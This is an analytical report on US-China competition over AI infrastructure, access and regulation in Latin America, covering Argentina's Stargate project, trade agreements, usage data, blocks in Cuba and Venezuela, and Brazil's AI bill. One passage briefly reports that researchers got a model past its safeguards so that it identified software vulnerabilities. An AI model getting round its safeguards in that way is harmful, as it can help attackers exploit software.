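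The main problem in a project like this is that each participant is waiting for another. Lenders want a long-term contract with a reliable customer, and the customer wants a site with enough power and a builder with money. A developer can announce the project before solving this problem because a letter of intent commits none of them. OpenAI keeps an option on a site, Sur Energy has a famous name to show investors, and the government gets good publicity. Milei's office announced Stargate two weeks before midterm elections, and Buenos Aires Times' *Investment or political marketing?* (2025) asked at the time who the promise was for.

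Sur Energy is a surprising candidate to break the deadlock. It had so little public record that critics called it a "phantom company", and its LinkedIn page had three posts in May 2026, all about Stargate. Kargieman previously built the satellite company Satellogic, which is worth about $800 million, but Stargate's headline figure is more than 30 times that.

Borrowing costs matter more to the project than cheap Patagonian wind power. On $25 billion of debt, each extra percentage point of interest costs $250 million a year, while all the site's electricity would cost about $220 million a year at $50 a megawatt-hour. Even free power would not make up for a loan one point more expensive than in Texas or Chile, and lenders have usually charged Argentina far more than that because of its history of defaults. The problem would be smaller if a large cloud company bought the chips with its own money,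 because the Argentine risk would then mainly affect the loan for the building. Finding a cloud partner is therefore at least as important as finding a site.

Data centres in general have plenty of funding. AgendAR cites estimates that five American companies will invest about $777 billion in 2026, up from $416 billion in 2025. It argues that countries are competing fiercely to host the sites, and that the winners offer reliable power, a grid connection, quick permits and a partner that can sign a long contract. Patagonia has cool weather, gas and wind, but needs more power lines and fibre. In July, Argentina's communications agency said it intended to create a second landing station for undersea cables to make the region more attractive.

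In early 2026 OpenAI dropped a 600-megawatt expansion of its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and chose to add capacity elsewhere, according to Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026). The Abilene site was already under development, and the Argentine project would be easier to postpone because it exists only in a letter of intent.

Argentine politics gives investors another reason to wait. The country elects a president in 2027, and a successor to Javier Milei might be less friendly to foreign companies. Luis Schilling of iMasons, an American association for the data-centre industry, has postponed a tour of Patagonian sites three times and says companies "would feel more comfortable if Milei was re-elected". Milei has also proposed a "Super RIGI" with larger tax cuts. This may eventually attract investors, but until Congress decides on it, they benefit from delaying.

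RIGI has worked better for oil and mining. A company that wants Argentine copper or shale gas has to invest in Argentina, whereas OpenAI can run the same model from almost anywhere with power and a good connection.

### The trade agreement

Argentina and the United States signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and Investment on February 5, 2026. Washington promised to remove its "reciprocal" tariffs on 1,675 Argentine products and to raise the preferential quota for Argentine beef from 20,000 to 100,000 tonnes in 2026, according to M24Digital's *Argentina y Estados Unidos firmaron un protocolo clave para el acuerdo comercial* (2026). In return, Argentina agreed to cut its own tariffs and made commitments on digital trade and minerals.

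The most important commitment for cloud computing concerns personal data. Argentine law restricts transfers of such data to countries without adequate protection. *What Does the Argentina–US Agreement Entail for IT Matters?*, by the law firm Marval, O'Farrell & Mairal, explains that Argentina undertook to recognise the United States as adequate. Once it does, a clinic in Córdoba could store patients' records in Virginia without special contract terms or the patients' consent to the transfer. This would make American cloud services easier to use, but it would not stop the clinic from renting a Huawei server in Buenos Aires. Argentina also made commitments on accepting American electronic signatures.

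Recognition could also cause trouble with the European Union, which considers Argentina's data protection adequate and so lets European companies send personal data there freely. In the United States, the EU extends the same treatment only to companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. If Argentina let European data travel on to any American company, the EU might reconsider Argentina's adequacy status.

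The two governments' joint statement of November 2025 was much looser on export controls. They committed to identifying ways to align their approaches to export controls and investment screening. This does not oblige Argentina to police Nvidia chips, though American rules apply to those chips in Argentina anyway.

Two other clauses limit Argentina's dealings with third countries. One commits it to prioritise the United States over "market-manipulating economies or enterprises" as a partner for copper, lithium and other critical minerals. That wording clearly refers to China, but Wright-Lee reports that the foreign minister, Pablo Quirno, said the agreement does not prevent Chinese investment in mining. The other clause, in the article on agriculture, forbids Argentina to make commitments to third countries that conflict with certain obligations to the United States, including its obligation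 to base food-safety rules on science. This clause is binding, since the treaty text in the World Trade Institute's *Argentina* (2026) uses "shall". In the next paragraph, the two countries only "intend to work together" on trade barriers elsewhere, which binds neither of them to a result.

| Subject | What Argentina agreed to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Recognise American protection as adequate | Binding once the agreement takes effect |
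| Export controls | Look for ways to align policy (2025 statement) | Political commitment |
| Critical minerals | Prioritise the United States as a partner | Binding once in effect, but vague |
| Food-safety commitments to third countries | Accept none that conflict with the agreement | Binding once in effect |

None of this was in force in early December 2026, because Argentina's Congress had to approve the agreement first. In August, Washington sent Jeff Goettman, a senior trade official, to Buenos Aires to press for ratification, according to El Litoral's *EEUU presiona a la Argentina para que apruebe un acuerdo de comercio* (2026). In October, Quirno signed an additional protocol to settle technical problems, but its full text was not public at the time. On November 30, Olveira's *El Acuerdo comercial con Estados Unidos va al Congreso* (2026) reported that Milei was going to send the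 agreement to Congress. He did so within days and wants approval by the end of the year, according to Punto Biz's *El Gobierno envió al Congreso el acuerdo comercial con Estados Unidos* (2026).

### What Argentina still gets from China

Milei has not banned Huawei, despite his alignment with Washington. The company runs a cloud data centre in Argentina and plans a second. In March 2026, American legislators complained that its market share there was growing. Argentina's mobile operators have long bought Huawei's network equipment, and the province of Jujuy bought a surveillance system from another Chinese company, ZTE, in 2019. The joint statement of November 2025 included no request for Argentina to remove any of this technology.

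Price probably helps explain why Argentine phone companies still use Chinese antennas, and Milei's politics may too. He wants the state to stay out of business, so it would be awkward for him to tell a phone company which antennas to buy. Replacing them would also cost money that his government has tried hard not to spend.

Argentina also still receives Chinese finance. Early in 2026, it received more than $130 million from China to restart a large hydroelectric project in Patagonia, Wright-Lee reports. The two countries' central banks also have an $18 billion currency swap, which lets Argentina draw on yuan when it runs short of reserves. In 2025, Milei's government renewed the part already in use. In October that year, the US Treasury arranged its own $20 billion swap with Argentina, which reduced the country's dependence on the Chinese swap but did not replace it.

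Argentina has moved much closer to Washington in its diplomacy than in its purchases. China is its second-largest trading partner and the United States its fourth, counting the European Union as one partner. In February 2026, the month of the trade agreement, Quirno met his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in Munich, and both pledged to strengthen their countries' "comprehensive strategic partnership".

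### Argentina as a regional standard

Dan Korn and Juan Cruz make the most ambitious case for the alliance in *The United States, Argentina, and Seizing the Moment for American AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They argue that a structured partnership with Argentina could make American AI, rather than Chinese AI, the standard across Latin America. Korn is a director at Microsoft, and Cruz handled the region at the National Security Council during Trump's first term.

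The proposal builds on Argentina's strengths: widespread internet access, 11 start-ups that have reached valuations of $1 billion, experience with nuclear power and a government that favours light regulation. It calls for the state to adopt cloud computing and AI widely, subsidise their adoption by small businesses, open its data, train workers and help adapt language models to Argentine Spanish. If this worked, other countries could copy it. Argentina would also support American positions in international talks on AI rules.

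Some of this is good advice whichever country's technology Argentina buys. A civil service that uses AI well would be more persuasive to Peru or Paraguay than another summit. But Microsoft would profit from several of the recommendations, and the paper does not explain why Argentina's neighbours would choose the same suppliers. Chileans and Brazilians already rent most of their cloud computing from American companies, so Argentina has little to add there. Huawei wins customers through price, service and local servers, and an agreement in Buenos Aires changes none of these.

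American investment has not followed political alignment with Washington very closely. Amazon is going ahead with a very large data centre in Chile, and Google is building one in Uruguay, whose president signed more than twelve agreements with China in February 2026. Argentina has joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, but its largest AI project still lacks a final contract. Companies in Argentina, Chile and Uruguay can all order Nvidia's best chips without the American licence that Brazilian companies have needed since a November 2026 rule.

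The partnership also depends heavily on two presidents. In October 2025 Trump said the United States would not be generous with Argentina if Milei lost the midterms. Milei won, but Trump's Republicans lost the US midterms in November 2026, and Vice-President JD Vance then cancelled a visit to Argentina, according to Perfil's *Pese a la derrota de Trump, Milei acelera la ratificación del acuerdo* (2026). Milei responded by speeding up ratification. A treaty approved by Congress would be harder for his successor to abandon than a friendship between leaders, but it would not oblige OpenAI to build anything.

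Even if OpenAI signs, Argentina may gain less than the $25 billion figure suggests. Perfil's *Argentinos* (2026), an opinion article, asks how much of that money would stay in the country. Kargieman expects thousands of construction jobs but only about 100 permanent ones, and says direct employment is not the reason to build the project. RIGI would reduce tax revenue, and most of the equipment would come from abroad.

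The best argument for the project is that its new power lines, wind farms and fibre could serve other users in Patagonia even if OpenAI later moved its work elsewhere. Argentina could also ask for part of the computing power for its universities and companies, but nothing public suggests that the letter of intent reserves any for them.

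## Which AI models Latin Americans use, and who can cut them off

Governments and large companies decide where cables and data centres go, but anyone with a phone can choose an AI model. Most Latin Americans who use one appear to choose an American chatbot, usually ChatGPT. The best-documented exception is Cuba, where Microsoft estimates that China's DeepSeek had 49% of the market in late 2025. ChatGPT and Claude were still unavailable in Venezuela in November 2026. In June of that year, an American export order led to the withdrawal of two new models from users everywhere. A foreign government could not cut off access to an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

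### How many people use AI

Microsoft publishes the most complete estimates of AI use by country. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft starts with anonymised usage data from its own software, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices.

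| Country | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 25.1% | 28.5% |
| Dominican Republic | 22.0% | 24.8% |
| Uruguay | 20.9% | 24.6% |
| Colombia | 20.4% | 24.5% |
| Panama | 20.3% | 23.3% |
| Chile | 19.6% | 22.7% |
| Argentina | 17.8% | 21.9% |
| Mexico | 16.7% | 20.1% |
| Brazil | 15.6% | 19.1% |
| Peru | 13.4% | 16.4% |
| Nicaragua | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| Haiti | 7.1% | 8.5% |
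| Cuba | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% |

Most of the larger countries have rates above the world average but well below the United States' 31.3%. Brazil's rate is modest, but with close to 150 million people of working age, it would have about 28 million users, compared with about a million in Costa Rica.

Local data centres seem to matter little for this kind of use. Costa Rica has far fewer than Brazil but a much higher rate of use. A chatbot hosted in Virginia works nearly as well as one hosted in São Paulo, so income, education and a good phone connection probably explain more of the difference.

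The measure counts someone who asked one question the same as a programmer who uses AI all day. It also depends on Microsoft's adjustments, especially in countries where few people use Windows computers. It doesn't break down usage by model.

### Which models they use

OpenAI said in August 2025 that Brazil was one of ChatGPT's three largest markets by weekly users. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 ranked Brazil third, after the United States and India, with 3.7% of total use of its chatbot, Claude. Brazil has about 2.6% of the world's population, so Brazilians use Claude somewhat more than average. Neither company's figures show its share of the Brazilian market, and both cover people who use the chatbot rather than businesses that build the model into their own software.

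StatCounter, a web analytics firm, compares chatbots by counting the visits they send to other websites. By this measure, ChatGPT was well ahead of its rivals in Latin America in 2025. The method misses every conversation in which the user doesn't click a link. It is also a poor guide to the use of Meta's assistant, which is built into WhatsApp, an app that nearly every Brazilian with a smartphone has.

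The main source on Chinese chatbots is Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), which estimates DeepSeek's market share around the world. It gives exact figures for only four countries: China (89%), Belarus (56%), Cuba (49%) and Russia (43%). DeepSeek's share was low in North America and Europe. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, since it sells its own AI assistant and is a major investor in OpenAI, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate DeepSeek's success.

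Downloads of open-weight models show a very different pattern. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) examined downloads from Hugging Face, the largest site for such models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads and American ones for just under 16%. These figures are worldwide and hard to convert into numbers of users. A company's software may download the same model hundreds of times while testing it, whereas a bank may download it once and use it to answer a million customers.

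The largest gap in the data concerns those customers. Someone who asks a bank's website about a loan can't tell whether the answer comes from GPT, Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei has 200 or more corporate customers for AI models in the region, which suggests that some of this hidden use is Chinese, but nobody appears to have measured how much. Chinese models could therefore have a much larger share of the software that businesses build than of chatbots, where American companies clearly lead.

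### Three routes to a model

Most people reach a model through an app or website. The developer can see roughly where each user is from their internet address, and may also ask for a phone number or bank card. To block a country, it refuses connections and cards from there. Users can get around the address check with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. Their own government can also block the app, as Brazil's Supreme Court did with the social network X in 2024.

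Companies generally use a model through a programming interface, which lets their software send it text and receive answers. For this they need a contract and an access key from the developer or a cloud company that resells the model. A VPN does little to help a bank get around a block, because the bank has to sign the contract in its own name. Losing access is also more serious for a company than for an individual user, because the company's product may stop working until its engineers have connected and tested another model.

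The third route is to download the model's weights (its trained parameters). The US government could order Hugging Face, which is based in New York, to block users in certain countries from downloading them. But those users could get the same files from another site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or copy them from a colleague.

| Route | Who can close it | What still works afterwards |
|---|---|---|
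| App or website | The developer, its government or the user's government | Nothing, unless the user hides their location |
| Programming interface | The developer, the cloud company or their governments | The company's software, once it switches to another model |
| Downloaded weights on a rented server | The cloud company or its government | The weights, on another server |
| Downloaded weights on the user's own server | Nobody abroad | The model, but perhaps without new versions or replacement chips |

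Downloaded weights therefore give the most security, but they require hardware and people who can run it. In early 2025, Eduardo Levy Yeyati and Soledad Guilera argued in Americas Quarterly's *DeepSeek Reveals Latin America's AI Crossroads* that DeepSeek's efficiency on mid-range machines could help countries with limited resources. This is true of small models. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 32 gigabytes and fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single Nvidia H100. DeepSeek's main model at the time had 671 billion parameters, so at the same precision it takes up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 on a server with eight H100s. A small company in Colombia would have to rent a larger machine or use a weaker model.

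Levy Yeyati and Guilera also worried that Latin Americans who used DeepSeek would supply data for China's AI ambitions. That risk applies to DeepSeek's own app but not to a downloaded copy of the model. They were also concerned that a model trained mainly on Chinese data might reflect a foreign view of the world, which applies to both.

### A Chinese model on an American cloud

Since September 2025, Amazon has offered two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models from its São Paulo cloud region. A Brazilian insurer can use one through the same Amazon account that holds its customer records. The text it sends to the model stays on Amazon's machines, and Alibaba doesn't receive it. The American government, but not the Chinese government, could demand any text that Amazon stores or order Amazon to drop the insurer as a customer.

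If Amazon dropped the insurer, the insurer could download the same Qwen model and run it elsewhere. With a closed model such as Claude, it would also have to change models. By using a Chinese model, the insurer has reduced one kind of American control without giving China access to its data.

This arrangement also makes it harder to say who is winning. The insurer appears in cloud spending statistics as a customer of an American company, but it would appear in a survey of models as a user of a Chinese one. The Chinese developer may earn little or nothing from it, because anyone can download an open-weight model for free. China gains mainly from engineers learning to work with Qwen and building tools for it.

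### Cuba: a large Chinese share of a small market

American companies withhold their AI models from Cuba, which has the lowest rate of AI use that Microsoft reports for any Latin American country. This is rough evidence that people without American models don't all switch to Chinese ones, because Cubans would then use AI about as much as their neighbours. Multiplying each country's rate of AI use in late 2025 by DeepSeek's share there gives an estimate of the proportion of people who used DeepSeek, assuming that these are shares of users.

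| Country | AI users per 1,000 people of working age | DeepSeek's share | DeepSeek users per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 163 | 89% | 145 |
| Belarus | 84 | 56% | 47 |
| Russia | 80 | 43% | 34 |
| Cuba | 61 | 49% | 30 |

In the Dominican Republic, 227 people in every 1,000 used AI. DeepSeek would need only 13% of those users to reach the same share of the population as it does in Cuba. So the American restrictions may have stopped far more Cubans from using American models than they led to use Chinese ones.

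That conclusion assumes that Cuba would otherwise resemble the Dominican Republic, which is doubtful. Cuba is poorer and has long blackouts, during which offices without power couldn't use AI models even if American law allowed it. Its government plans to bring virtual assistants and automated procedures into public offices that lack basic resources, according to 14ymedio's *Entre apagones y oficinas sin recursos* (2026).

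Lack of internet access is a weaker explanation. *Estados Unidos y la guerra digital contra Cuba, una breve historia* (2024), published by the Cuban state outlet Cubadebate, counted 7.5 million Cubans online, more than 70% of the population. Microsoft's average for the Global South is 65.7% online, yet people there are more than twice as likely as Cubans to use AI. But the number of people online doesn't measure how fast or expensive their connections are. Cubadebate also complained that more than 200 online services and applications, including Zoom, were unavailable to Cubans, so AI is only a small part of a much broader American embargo.

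Price and choice of phone also affect which chatbot people use. *ChatGPT, Gemini o Claude* (Sánchez, 2026), a guide for small businesses in Cuba, notes that the paid versions of these American chatbots cost about $20 a month and require an international card, which many Cuban businesses find hard to get. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, but the American companies also offer free versions. In many places, DeepSeek did well where it was the default chatbot on Chinese phones, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Cubans with such phones might have used DeepSeek even without any restrictions.

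The 49% figure may be too high, because Microsoft could count a Cuban who reaches ChatGPT through a VPN in Spain as a user in Spain. Sánchez assumes that readers can already open at least one of the three American chatbots, though access varies, so the restrictions evidently don't block everyone.

Evidence from other countries is inconclusive. Belarus and Russia also have restricted access to American services, and DeepSeek has a large share in both, which is consistent with the idea that restrictions help Chinese models. But restrictions don't clearly reduce total AI use. In early 2026, 9.6% of people in Belarus and 9.5% in Russia used AI, compared with 9.4% in Ukraine, where American chatbots are available. Ukraine is also an imperfect comparison because it is at war. DeepSeek's success in African countries where people can use ChatGPT shows that a free product and good distribution can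 be enough without restrictions.

The restrictions probably explain a good part of DeepSeek's large share in Cuba, while poverty and bad infrastructure explain much of the low overall use. The available figures can't separate these effects precisely.

### Venezuela: a friendlier government, the same error message

Venezuela should be a better test because its relations with Washington changed so suddenly. Delcy Rodríguez became acting president in January 2026, after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, and has since worked with the Trump administration. But Venezuelans who open ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot or Claude still get a message that the service is unavailable in their region. La Verdad's *Delcy Rodríguez ordena gestionar desbloqueo de plataformas de IA en el país* (2026) reports that on November 20 Rodríguez told the foreign minister, Oliver Blanco, not to sleep until AI platforms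 were completely unblocked.

Blanco can't solve this by talking to Washington alone. *Venezuela Seeks Access to ChatGPT and Claude* (Silva Santos, 2026) points out that American companies decide who gets access. La Verdad attributes such blocks mostly to American sanctions and regulations. But the sanctions on Venezuela were aimed mainly at its government and oil industry and never amounted to a full embargo like Cuba's. A company could therefore leave Venezuela off its list of supported countries because the market is too small to justify the legal work, even if Washington would allow the service. On December 1, *Damasco gestiona el acceso oficial a OpenAI en Venezuela* (Últimas Noticias, 2026) reported that Damasco, a Venezuelan electronics retailer, was in talks with OpenAI about official access.

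Anthropic has made its rules more explicit. Its new terms, which took effect on November 12, keep Venezuela and Cuba off the list of supported countries, according to Mundinews' *La letra pequeña de Anthropic que complica el acceso de Claude* (2026). The terms exclude companies registered in those countries and anyone physically there, even employees of foreign organisations. They also apply to customers who reach Claude through another provider, so a Venezuelan company can't avoid them by buying Claude from Amazon.

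Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* also bars companies anywhere in the world that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places such as China. China's State Grid owns nearly all of CGE, a large Chilean electricity distributor. CGE therefore appears to be barred from using Claude, though it could still use DeepSeek or Qwen.

Microsoft's data can't yet show how Venezuelans have responded to the blocks. Its estimate for Venezuela was 10.3% in early 2026, the same as for Guyana, Suriname and French Guiana, and the four figures also matched each other in both halves of 2025. Microsoft probably calculated one rate for the whole group. If OpenAI opens its service in Venezuela, separate estimates for the country from before and after would be much better evidence than the comparison with Cuba. A large fall in DeepSeek's share would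 suggest that Venezuelans had used it mainly because they couldn't use ChatGPT.

### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026, Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described the AI industry as "kind of frozen in place". Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, which quoted Remler, attributed this to "the Anthropic decision", a US Commerce Department order that restricted access to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both had the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

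Anthropic released both models on June 9. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere, including those working for Anthropic in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

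Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). Fable returned worldwide the next day, which Bove (2026) also reported in Fortune.

Latin Americans therefore lost access to Fable for 19 days, after having it for three. So did Americans, and customers could keep using older versions of Claude because Anthropic suspended only these two models. A Mexican software company would have had some annoying work to do, but few businesses could have become dependent on a model in three days.

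The government approved Mythos's return only for a set of American organisations, on June 26, and Anthropic had restored their access by June 30. Anthropic was then still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including some abroad. Mythos 5.2, the successor, came out in November and is open to cybersecurity and biomedical organisations that apply, according to Anthropic's announcement. It is unclear whether any in Latin America have access, but they would have good reason to want it. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Costa Rica's treasury lost the use of its payment systems in a 2022 hack.

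The legal claim behind the order may matter more than the interruption. Lutnick treated using a model as an export, which Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls an unprecedented use of these laws. The claim contradicted the Bureau of Industry and Security's long-standing advice that remote access was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But the department dropped the order without renouncing the power, so Latin American companies can't be sure the department won't use it again.

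The security case for the order also looks weak. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in restoring access to its model, but if the finding is right, the order kept foreigners from using an American model for something a Chinese one could also do.

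Former American officials expect such decisions to help China. Saif Khan, who advised a previous commerce secretary, told Axios that much of the world would probably come to prefer Chinese open-weight models over the strongest American ones, "at least on the margin". Emily Weinstein, formerly of the Commerce Department, compared China's approach with Huawei's, saying China can offer models, often with the infrastructure to run them, free or at a much lower cost.

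Khan's argument is sound for businesses that need a service to last for years, such as a hospital choosing software to read its records. It is less convincing for ordinary chatbot users, who can quickly switch apps and probably never noticed the order. Neither official offered evidence from Latin America, and Microsoft's latest figures end in March 2026, so it is too early to say whether anyone in the region switched.

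### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover installing restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers.

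| | American order of June 2026 | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Two models from one company | 23 technologies |
| Use through an app or interface | Needed a licence | Exempt |
| Weights already public | Not covered | Exempt |
| Duration | 18 days | Not yet final |

On paper, China's draft would disrupt Latin American users less than the American order did. Someone in Bogotá could still use DeepSeek's app, and a company with a copy of Qwen could keep it.

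The draft could still affect future models. It would create a simplified licensing procedure for open-source exports, so Chinese developers might need permission to publish new weights. If Beijing decided its best models were too valuable to give away, Latin American companies would be left with older versions that slowly fell behind. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

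The controls could also change where Chinese companies run their models. Alibaba might need a licence to install a restricted model in its São Paulo data centres, but it would not need one to let Brazilians use the same model on machines in China. The controls would therefore favour "token export" from sites such as Shantou, which Beijing could cut off more easily than a service running in Brazil.

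### Latam-GPT

Latin America also has its own model, Latam-GPT. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) led its development, with help from universities, libraries, foundations and government bodies in several other countries. In early 2025, Levy Yeyati and Guilera expected it that June, but Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, did not present it until February 2026.

The developers wanted a model that knew more about the region's history, law, literature and ways of speaking than American and Chinese models do. They collected more than eight terabytes of data, some of it from institutions that had never put their material online. The budget was about $550,000, mostly from the regional development bank CAF and CENIA itself. That would buy about nine to fourteen accelerators, at $40,000 to $60,000 for each one and its share of a server.

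They could afford this because they started from an existing model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. CENIA continued its training on about 300 billion tokens of regional text. By the common rule of six operations per parameter per token, that would take about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. An H100 running at a realistic 400 trillion operations a second would need almost 90,000 hours, which would cost about $260,000 at a rental price of $3 an hour. The budget is therefore plausible for adapting a model. Training one like Llama from the beginning would have taken about 50 times as much computing, because Meta used about 15 trillion tokens.

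CENIA built the first version of Latam-GPT from a Meta model on Amazon's cloud, and planned to move later work to a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile. Neither American company can take Latam-GPT back, because CENIA has the weights. But to build a better version, CENIA will again depend on outside developers for a strong open-weight model to start from. Chinese developers such as Alibaba now publish some of the best.

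Latam-GPT has had little visible effect on what people use. CENIA designed it as a base for other software, not as a rival to ChatGPT, so it would barely show up in surveys of chatbots even if it did well. At the launch, the Chilean company Digevo said it would use the model for customer service. There appear to be no public figures on how many organisations use it now, and no independent tests showing that it beats larger foreign models on questions about the region.

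Researchers could run such tests fairly easily by asking Latam-GPT, the original Llama and a recent Qwen model the same questions about topics such as Peruvian labour law or Paraguayan slang. If Latam-GPT beat only Llama, the regional data would have helped, but a company in Lima would still have little reason to choose it over Qwen. A public agency might want it anyway, because CENIA can say more about the model's regional training data than most commercial developers will say about what went into their models.

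## What the rivalry does to AI safety rules

A government has four main tools for making the AI used in its country safe. It can pass a law, test models before using them, write conditions into public contracts, and agree on rules with other countries. Foreign suppliers and governments try to influence all four. Brazil has the region's most ambitious bill, which domestic politics has visibly delayed more than foreign pressure has. The region is weakest at testing, where it relies heavily on results from the US government, which is also trying to sell American AI.

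### Brazil's bill

Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338, passed the Senate in December 2024. The Senate's version would ban a few uses, such as systems that manipulate people into harming themselves. It treats hiring, medical diagnosis and access to public services as high-risk. A company that builds or uses AI for these purposes would have to assess the likely effects, test for discrimination, keep records and have a person supervise the system. Anyone harmed by a decision could ask for an explanation and demand a human review. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, would have to assess the risks before release.

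These duties apply to companies that use a model as well as to its developer. If a Brazilian hospital ran Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers, Brazilian regulators could hold the hospital responsible even if Alibaba ignored them. The maximum fine is R$50 million per violation, or $8 million to $10 million. That is a tiny amount for Google, but regulators could also suspend a system, which would do the company much more harm.

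The lower house has repeatedly postponed its vote. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, said the text was still being written and needed an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July the house postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). By October 1 the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). The house does not appear to have voted by early December.

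One of the hardest disputes is about copyright, because the Senate's version would make developers pay for Brazilian works they use in training. At a debate in August, experts and officials wanted the law to protect journalists and artists without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

American companies have an obvious interest in Brazil's AI bill. Prado (2026) reports in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* that Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the lower house's version, visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip and has argued for looser AI rules. He also handled the bill for Redata, the tax regime for data centres, in the lower house. Humberto Ribeiro, a director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, said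 it was hard not to suspect that the industry's interests were at stake.

The trip is weak evidence of influence, since anyone writing an AI law has good reason to talk to AI companies. Changes to the bill are better evidence. Before the Senate vote in 2024, senators took the algorithms that recommend posts on social networks off the high-risk list, which suited the large American platforms. But many Brazilian politicians opposed the high-risk listing for their own reasons, so the companies may not have needed to persuade them.

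Brazil has some protection in the meantime. Its data protection law lets people ask for a review of automated decisions, although a presidential veto in 2019 removed the guarantee of a human reviewer. In June 2026 a lower house committee approved a separate consumer bill that would restore human review and require audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The electoral court has also set rules on AI in campaigns, including a ban on deepfakes.

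### Chile, Peru and El Salvador

| Country | Law or bill | Progress | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | PL 2338 | Passed the Senate in December 2024 | Bans, duties for high-risk uses, fines |
| Chile | AI bill of 2024 | Passed the lower house in October 2025 | Similar risk categories, but companies classify their own systems |
| Peru | Law of 2023 and regulation of 2025 | In force, with duties phased in by sector | Bans, plus transparency and human oversight for high-risk uses |
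| El Salvador | AI promotion law of 2025 | In force | Investment, research and a national AI agency |

Brazil, Chile and Peru all sort AI by risk, much as the European Union does in its AI Act. The EU sells the region far less AI than the United States does, but it has probably had more influence on these rules than the United States or China. Lawmakers could copy a finished European law, while the United States had no general AI law.

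Peru is the most interesting case because its AI rules already apply. Its 2025 regulation gives sectors such as health, education and finance less time to comply than farming or mining. The authority in charge is part of the prime minister's office, so punishing another ministry may be awkward. Peru also shows that a country can regulate AI while depending on foreign companies for it.

Courts can restrict AI systems without an AI law. Argentine judges suspended Buenos Aires' facial recognition system on privacy grounds, as LatinAmerican Post's *Latin America's Digital Non-Alignment Gains Ground in the AI Crossfire* notes. The city was accountable for how it used the system, regardless of which country the software came from.

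### Rubio's cable and the trade agreements

On February 18, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed a cable ordering American diplomats to oppose foreign limits on how American technology companies handle data. Reuters saw the cable, and The Jerusalem Post (2026) carried its report. Rubio wanted "a more assertive international data policy" and told diplomats to track proposals to restrict data flows, argue against data localization, and promote the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, a group that includes the United States and Mexico.

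Rubio argued that such laws raise costs, limit AI and cloud services, and can help governments censor people. He also accused China, without giving much detail, of combining attractive infrastructure projects with restrictive data policies so that it could use the data for surveillance.

He is partly right about localization. Storing data locally does not remove foreign governments' claims to it, and a small country that insists on local servers may lose the service. But the cable also criticised the EU's data protection law, on which Brazil modelled its own, for its rules on processing and transfers. Those rules do more for safety than localization does, because they also limit what a company may do with the data.

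Reuters' account concentrates on Europe, and there is no public evidence that the cable changed a bill in Latin America. Trade talks have been more effective. Two weeks before the cable, Argentina agreed to recognise American data protection as adequate. Guatemala promised in November 2025 to let data move freely across trusted borders and not to discriminate against American digital services. In its trade investigation of Brazil, the United States also objects to the country's limits on sending personal data abroad.

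Brazil has a reason to resist US pressure to loosen its data protection law. In September 2025 the European Commission proposed giving Brazil the same adequacy status as Argentina, and a weaker law could put that at risk.

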